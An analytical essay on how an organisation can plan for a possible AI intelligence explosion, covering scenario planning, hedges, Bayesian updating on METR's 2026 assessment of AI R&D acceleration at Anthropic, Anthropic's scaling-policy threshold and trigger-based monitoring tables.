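Stefan Michel argues in IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023) that scenario planning works for a single uncertainty, such as the oil price, but not for AI. He lists 24 technologies that interact with AI's development, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and reports that they can combine in 16,777,239 ways. (The figure came from ChatGPT and is slightly wrong, since 24 technologies have 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible subsets.) He recommends that companies learn by using AI and adapt as they go.

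Shell's scenarios, however, had to account for many interacting countries, fuels and markets. Wack calls scenarios that only vary the oil price unhelpful. His team simplified the problem by asking what each participant would want to do.

An organisation also doesn't need a separate scenario for every combination of causes. The accounting-software firm cares about when customers start to leave, how fast they leave and whether it can sell AI services. Millions of combinations could lead to the same outcome on all three, and the firm would respond to them all the same way.

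Michel is right that some surprises will be missing from any list. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Shell did not anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall, despite all its experience. This is a good reason to keep spare cash and to learn by using AI, but an insurer can't rely on learning alone to decide whether to sign a five-year policy today.

### Actions that hold up across futures

Some actions are worth taking in nearly every scenario. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a chemical producer it calls Alchemy, which tested its Asian supply-chain strategy against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, the projects that suited most of the scenarios were going smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one.

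Short contracts keep an organisation free to change course if AI improves quickly or a government stops it from improving. They usually cost more per month, and a supplier may refuse to renew when demand jumps. An organisation can partly solve this by paying for the right to extend a contract at a fixed price.

*Staged spending* works in a similar way. A company can build half a plant now and design the site so that it can add the rest later. But waiting is a disadvantage when rivals can move first. Chermack and colleagues describe "option games", which combine scenarios with calculations of how competitors would respond, to decide when early commitment is worth more than flexibility. The gap between stages also has to be shorter than the warning time, since a second stage that takes a year to build is of little use in an explosion that is over in six months.

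Security is useful whether AI progress is fast, slow or paused, because attackers can already use today's models. O'Reilly advises firms to give AI agents access only to what they need, keep a person in charge of high-stakes actions and record why an agent did something. O'Reilly also warns against products that are profitable only while investors subsidise the price of AI. Running routine work on small models that the firm controls would help if prices rose or electricity ran short.

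*Retained human skills* matter most if AI progress stalls, a pause prevents the release of an expected system, or a supplier fails. They also help people notice when an AI system is wrong. A firm that automates its claims department could keep a few experienced staff who handle a sample of claims by hand every month. This costs money whatever happens, and the skills might be worth little after a fast intelligence explosion. It therefore makes sense to keep enough people to restart the work, but not enough to do all of it.

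*Financial hedges* could pay out in the scenarios that hurt the organisation most. With losses of $12 million a month, the accounting-software firm's amended plan would leave it $7.2 million short if an explosion arrived in month 24. Suppose the firm had paid $2 million a year for options on chipmakers' shares, which would pay $20 million if the shares rose sharply. If they did, the firm would survive with $8.8 million, after subtracting the $4 million it had paid for the options.

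Such a hedge can fail in several ways. The profits from an explosion might go to companies whose shares the firm hadn't chosen, or the shares might have risen before it bought the options. The options could expire a month too early. After a severe shock, the seller might be unable to pay, and money might buy much less of what the firm needs. A firm can therefore use a hedge to cover a modest shortfall, but shouldn't rely on one for its survival.

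### Surviving 2027 either way

Zvi Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than would be available if superintelligence arrived in 2027. He also considers a plan bad if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He adds that companies or governments might slow or pause AI development, which would also delay those events.

Committing now fails the second half of the test, and waiting fails the first half if the explosion is fast. The amended staged plan passes both halves, because the organisation would survive an explosion in any month of 2027, even if it lost $12 million a month, and would still have $31 million after three years with no explosion.

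A firm's plan passes a scenario if it keeps the firm solvent. The plan doesn't have to make superintelligence go well, and Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make that likely if someone builds superintelligence in 2027. The firm can also leave out scenarios in which an intelligence explosion would ruin it under any plan.

### How probability comes back in

The double test implicitly relies on a judgment about probability, because it rejects any plan that would fail if an explosion happened in 2027. That is reasonable for someone who, like Mowshowitz, thinks such an explosion is a realistic possibility. Someone who put the chance at one in 100,000 would see no reason to spend $29 million preparing for it. People don't expect an accounting firm's plan to survive an asteroid impact in 2027, because they think an impact is too unlikely.

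Choosing which scenarios to include therefore always involves a judgement of probability. Shell's team dropped its scenarios of sufficient oil in 1973 because it found them implausible. It based this partly on an estimate that each oil region had only a 30% chance of yielding the necessary discoveries, which made success in all of them very unlikely. The NASA leaders also dropped a commercial spaceflight scenario because they found it implausible, but their judgement was much worse.

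The percentage of futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the firm chooses to test, however many simulations it runs. When the firm considers losses of up to $12 million a month, the amended staged plan fails in 13 of 264 futures, or 5%. If it had considered losses of up to $20 million, the plan would fail in 190 of 456, or 42%. If it had stopped at $8 million, even the original staged plan would have survived every explosion, and the firm would have seen no reason to pay for faster rebuilding. A planner should therefore never report these percentages as the chance of failure.

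An organisation can at least make this judgement visible by listing the scenarios it left out and why. It can also calculate a break-even probability for any scenario that changes the plan. Suppose surviving a fast explosion is worth $200 million to the firm's owners, and the amended plan costs them $28.8 million more than waiting if no explosion comes. If we ignore slow explosions and pauses, the break-even probability of a fast explosion is 28.8/228.8, or about 13%. The directors still have to decide whether they think the actual probability is higher or lower than that.

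## Monitoring the evidence and setting triggers for action

Directors who have settled on a probability also need to decide what evidence would change it and what they would then do. This is easier to decide before the evidence arrives. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much Anthropic's AI progress had sped up, and people who accepted the figures still disagreed widely about what the figures meant.

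### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

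The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's model scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This range is wider than the statistical interval, probably because it allows for doubts about the index itself.

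METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With a 1.9-fold pace, 80% of the 0.9 gain is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a pace about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, but thought causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. Staff said AI systems mainly assisted researchers and did little research entirely on their own.

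METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed data.

The index could exaggerate the acceleration because it covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on "messy" tasks may be slower (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The index could also understate the acceleration, since METR had evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text).

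Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its staff disagreed about how to interpret even the full evidence.

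The judgement is worth taking seriously partly because it went against what METR's team had expected. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on computing power. People who change their minds after seeing the data are more persuasive than those who find what they predicted, though a whole team can still misread the same evidence.

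The report also shows how much a public indicator can miss. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models the company had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace.

### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

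Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If capability is to grow twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra growth. They would need to improve three times as fast as before if they had supplied half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

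Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Discovering improvements two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so to keep up the new pace for several months, the gain from AI has to keep growing. Cotra's estimate for the present is about tenfold. This means that researchers work as if they had ten days in every ordinary day. Giving each researcher ten colleagues would help less, because they would get in one another's way.

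The tenfold figure is sensitive to its inputs. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace would imply about 2 to 25 times as much labour, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. The figure also depends on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers would need to be 3.7 times as productive if the exponent were 0.7, but 21 times as productive if it were 0.3.

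Cotra's reasoning can also be applied in reverse to test a sceptic's position. Someone who thinks AI makes Anthropic's researchers only twice as productive should expect algorithms to improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall capability 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That capability speedup is at or just below the bottom of METR's range, so this person has to believe either that the index is misleading or that something other than AI caused most of the acceleration.

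### Evidence for a smaller effect

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam defends the first of these positions with data on how AI systems perform in real work at Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the models could complete research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. From June to October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict.

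These data don't directly contradict METR's finding, since they come from other companies and measure how long a task AI can do, not how fast Anthropic's models are improving. A system that reliably does 16-minute jobs could help a researcher a great deal, but it is harder to see how it could make someone ten times as fast at everything, including choosing what to work on.

Naam also notes that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can speed up by copying methods others have shown to work, but only until it takes the lead.

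The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. METR's result does not refute this, because it rules out only faster growth in training compute. The two explanations also overlap, since money spent on running AI agents is higher spending and the research those agents do is a contribution from AI. The difference matters for a forecast because a speed-up that a company has to buy will last only as long as its budget keeps growing.

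Anthropic's staff gave figures close to Cotra's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

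Part of the problem is that "12 times" can describe one task or the whole job. If a programmer writes code 12 times as fast but spends half the working day on other things, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and proposes a stricter test: whether the company would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee work four hours in each hour, meetings included. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely.

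People's reports of how much AI speeds up their work can be wrong. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster (METR, 2025).

In a second trial, which began in August 2025, ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates of time saved too low, because the developers who gained most from AI did not want to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

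So the self-reports are probably too high and the second trial's estimate too low. An 18% saving in time makes a person about 1.2 times as fast, far less than 12 times. The trial also tested older systems on different work, so it doesn't measure how much Anthropic's unreleased models speed up its researchers.

### Updating the probability

An organisation can turn a report like METR's into a change of probability by asking one question: how much more likely would this evidence be if an intelligence explosion were coming than if it were not? The answer is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

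new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The software firm that had to choose between full commitment, staged commitment and its ordinary plan starts with a 20% probability of an explosion within its planning period, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose it thinks a finding like METR's had a 60% chance of appearing if an explosion is coming in that period, and a 20% chance if not. The ratio of these chances is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to 43%.

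However, the firm has seen only METR's conclusion and a few of the numbers, not the full evidence. METR could have reached the same conclusion by misreading ambiguous data, so the report was more likely to appear in a world without an explosion than the firm first assumed. If the firm raises its estimate of that chance from 20% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability of an explosion rises to only 27%.

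The redactions therefore remove most of the report's value to the firm. Full commitment is better than staged commitment by about $31 million in expected value at a probability of 43%, but by less than $2 million at 27%, which is just above the break-even probability of 26%. If the ratio were 1.4 instead of 1.5, the firm would stay with staged commitment. Nobody can tell those two ratios apart, so this report alone does not justify an expensive change of plan.

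The 60% and 20% also determine how far the firm should lower its estimate after good news. If METR had found no acceleration, the ratio would have been 0.4 to 0.8, or one half, and the probability would have fallen from 20% to 11%. A firm that raises its estimate after an alarming report but doesn't lower it after a reassuring one will drift towards a high number whatever happens.

Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. Cotra, Mowshowitz and the newspapers were all discussing one assessment, and the AI Futures Project's November revision was also based mainly on it, so the firm should apply the ratio only once. It should also check that its 20% does not already reflect the news, as it would if someone on the panel had seen Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7.

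Contrary evidence needs a ratio as well. If the firm thinks Naam's data are 0.7 times as likely with an explosion as without one, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, and the final estimate is 21%, almost where it began.

### How early anyone could detect an acceleration

METR's measurement suggests that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but it does not establish that the pace will keep rising. An intelligence explosion requires continued increases unless the first jump is very large, and useful AI assistants could raise the pace only once. An observer has to see the pace change several times to tell a one-time increase from a compounding one, and by then much of the warning time may have gone.

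Li and colleagues calculate how long it takes, under ideal conditions, to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. In their model, improvements arrive one at a time at random moments. The average wait between them stays the same if progress is steady, and shrinks by a fixed proportion after each improvement if it is accelerating. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting pace and how strong the acceleration would be, and has to work out only which of the two processes is under way.

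To keep the chance of error at 5% in either direction, the observer needs about this many improvements:

n = (12 × z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

Here z is 1.645, the value for a 5% error, and h is the size of each improvement. The exponent ε is λ − β from the growth equation, which is 0.39 in Chan and colleagues' worked example. If each improvement makes software 10% better, ℓ is 0.037 and the observer needs 29 improvements. By then, software is about 16 times as good as when the observer started watching.

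So many are necessary because each improvement speeds up the next by less than 4%. The waits between improvements vary at random by about as much as their average, so a few short waits in a row could easily be luck. The table gives the results for three sizes of improvement, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. "Months left" is the average time until the model reaches infinity. The formula is least accurate in the last row.

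| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Progress by then | Months elapsed | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 29 | 16-fold | 11 | 6 |
| 100% | 8 | 256-fold | 17 | 2 |

Real observers are much worse off. Li and colleagues think that someone who did not know the starting pace might need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. Outsiders also see model releases and papers, often months late, rather than the improvements themselves. But an observer with METR's access has evidence the model leaves out, such as what researchers say they use AI for, and could reach a conclusion sooner.

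In this model, waiting doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the date relative to the time left, either. If each improvement doubles software quality, the time left always averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, but in one case in 20 it is less than 2.1 times.

An organisation can use that lower figure to decide when to start its response. A response that takes twelve months, and must be ready in time with 95% probability, has to begin while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the worked example the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so it is already too late for a twelve-month response to meet that standard. A six-month response has to begin before the doubling time falls below 2.8 months, and a four-month response before it falls below 1.9 months. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, and a firm's customers could leave well before these dates. But the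 calculation gives a good reason to spend money on shortening the response instead of waiting for a clearer signal.

### Anthropic's threshold

A *trigger* is an observation, fixed in advance, that requires an organisation to take a stated action. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes such a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of that research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

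In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). In early November, the company said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report that same week and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

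The policy's wording is compatible with both views. METR compared the current rate of progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, which could be higher. The policy also counts progress the company expects, so two people with the same data could disagree if they expect different amounts of progress.

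Measurement uncertainty also makes it unclear whether the threshold has been met. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes how likely different values are, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A rule that applies when the central estimate reaches 2 would not yet have been met, but one that applies unless the company can exclude a doubling would have been met some time ago. Anyone who copies this threshold should therefore say how sure they need to be. It makes sense to require less certainty for a cheap, easily reversed action, such as adding staff to a monitoring team, than for dismissing half the workforce.

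The filing is weak evidence in itself. Companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong, and "may imminently" gives neither a date nor a probability. The change since August makes it worth noticing. METR reviewed the August report and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outside organisation that relied on the company's statement would have learned of the change about three months late.

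### What went wrong with a staff survey

An earlier Anthropic assessment shows how a badly designed indicator can fail to give a warning. In February 2026 the company argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company's other tests had mostly saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

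The lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out, someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would both have chosen it. Even a unanimous answer of "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard. But if a company questions only the people who gave worrying answers, any corrections can only make the results less worrying. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that their answers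 would help decide whether a higher safety level applied.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "very unlikely" (below 1%). It also suggested tracking earlier signs of change, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

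METR also criticised the survey for asking about replacing a researcher, because AI progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. An organisation whose trigger is full automation could therefore miss an intelligence explosion that begins without it.

### Choosing indicators

Few indicators are updated often, hard to misread and independent of the companies they describe. Benchmark indices are public, but progress on them can speed up for reasons that will not recur. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That change of method may not be repeated, and the data did not allow a precise estimate of the new growth rate.

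A single model can also be misleading. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Claude Mythos Preview was so far above the trend because Anthropic used an unusual amount of computing power. If so, later models might fall back towards the old pace. A trigger should therefore require results from at least two models, or results from one model and a separate kind of evidence.

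Revenue is harder to manipulate than a benchmark, but organisations that track it should look at each company separately, because combined revenue growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company starts with a tenth of the revenue and grows tenfold a year while the rest grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

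The best indicator for most organisations is probably one they can measure themselves. A firm can keep a private set of tasks from its own work, run each new AI model on them and record how many it completes without help. Because the tasks are private, developers cannot train a model specifically to do well on them, and the results bear directly on the firm's business. The results are weak evidence of whether an explosion is under way elsewhere, so the firm also needs an outside measure of the pace of AI progress.

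### From indicator to action

The table lists four triggers, with illustrative thresholds, for the accounting-software firm that has the amended staged plan. The firm can rebuild its products in four months and cancel its computing contract at three months' notice.

| Indicator | Threshold | Action | Owner | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates of the pace at leading AI developers | At least twice the old pace in two reports, using different data | Double the team that prepares replacement products | Head of engineering | 2 months |
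| AI's success on the firm's private set of accounting tasks | 60% completed without help, by two models in a row | Start rebuilding the products | Chief executive | 4 months |
| New customer sign-ups | 15% below the same month a year earlier, two months running, with no other clear cause | Start rebuilding and stop other new projects | Finance director | 4 months |
| Government limits on AI services | A law or order that would stop the firm selling its new services | Give notice on the computing contract | Head of legal affairs | 3 months |

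METR's November report would count as one of the two reports in the first row. The action in that row costs little and is reversible, so its threshold can be fairly low. Rebuilding the products is expensive, so the firm waits for evidence about its own market before doing it. The fall in sign-ups is a late warning, but it is useful if the first two indicators fail.

The lead time has to include the time it takes to decide. If the board meets every three months and must approve the rebuilding, a four-month response can take seven months. On Li and colleagues' figures, the firm would then have to begin while the doubling time was still 3.3 months, instead of 1.9 months. The board can avoid this delay by approving the action in advance and giving the owner the authority to carry it out.

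The trigger's owner should not be someone whose project the action would cancel, since that person would have a strong motive to find fault with the data. It also helps if someone else collects the figures, and if anyone who wants to overrule the trigger has to give their reasons in writing.

The more often a firm checks an indicator, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. Suppose an indicator has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold through random error at each quarterly check. Over three years, or 12 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the firm acts only after two crossings in a row, the chance falls below 3%, provided that the errors are independent. But waiting for the second crossing takes another three months, which is too long if the response has to be ready quickly. Monthly checks would shorten the delay, though errors in consecutive months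 are more likely to have the same cause.

An indicator can also stop working without anybody noticing. Anthropic's tests saturated, and METR's measurement depended on an invitation that the company need not repeat. Each trigger should therefore have a deadline for new data. If none has arrived by then, the trigger's owner has to find a replacement indicator or bring the matter to the board, because the absence of a warning is not informative when nobody is measuring.

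The firm should also decide in advance when to end these measures. It might return the enlarged team to other work if two later reports show a pace below 1.3 times the old one. Without such a rule, temporary measures tend to become permanent, and managers who know that will be reluctant to approve them next time.
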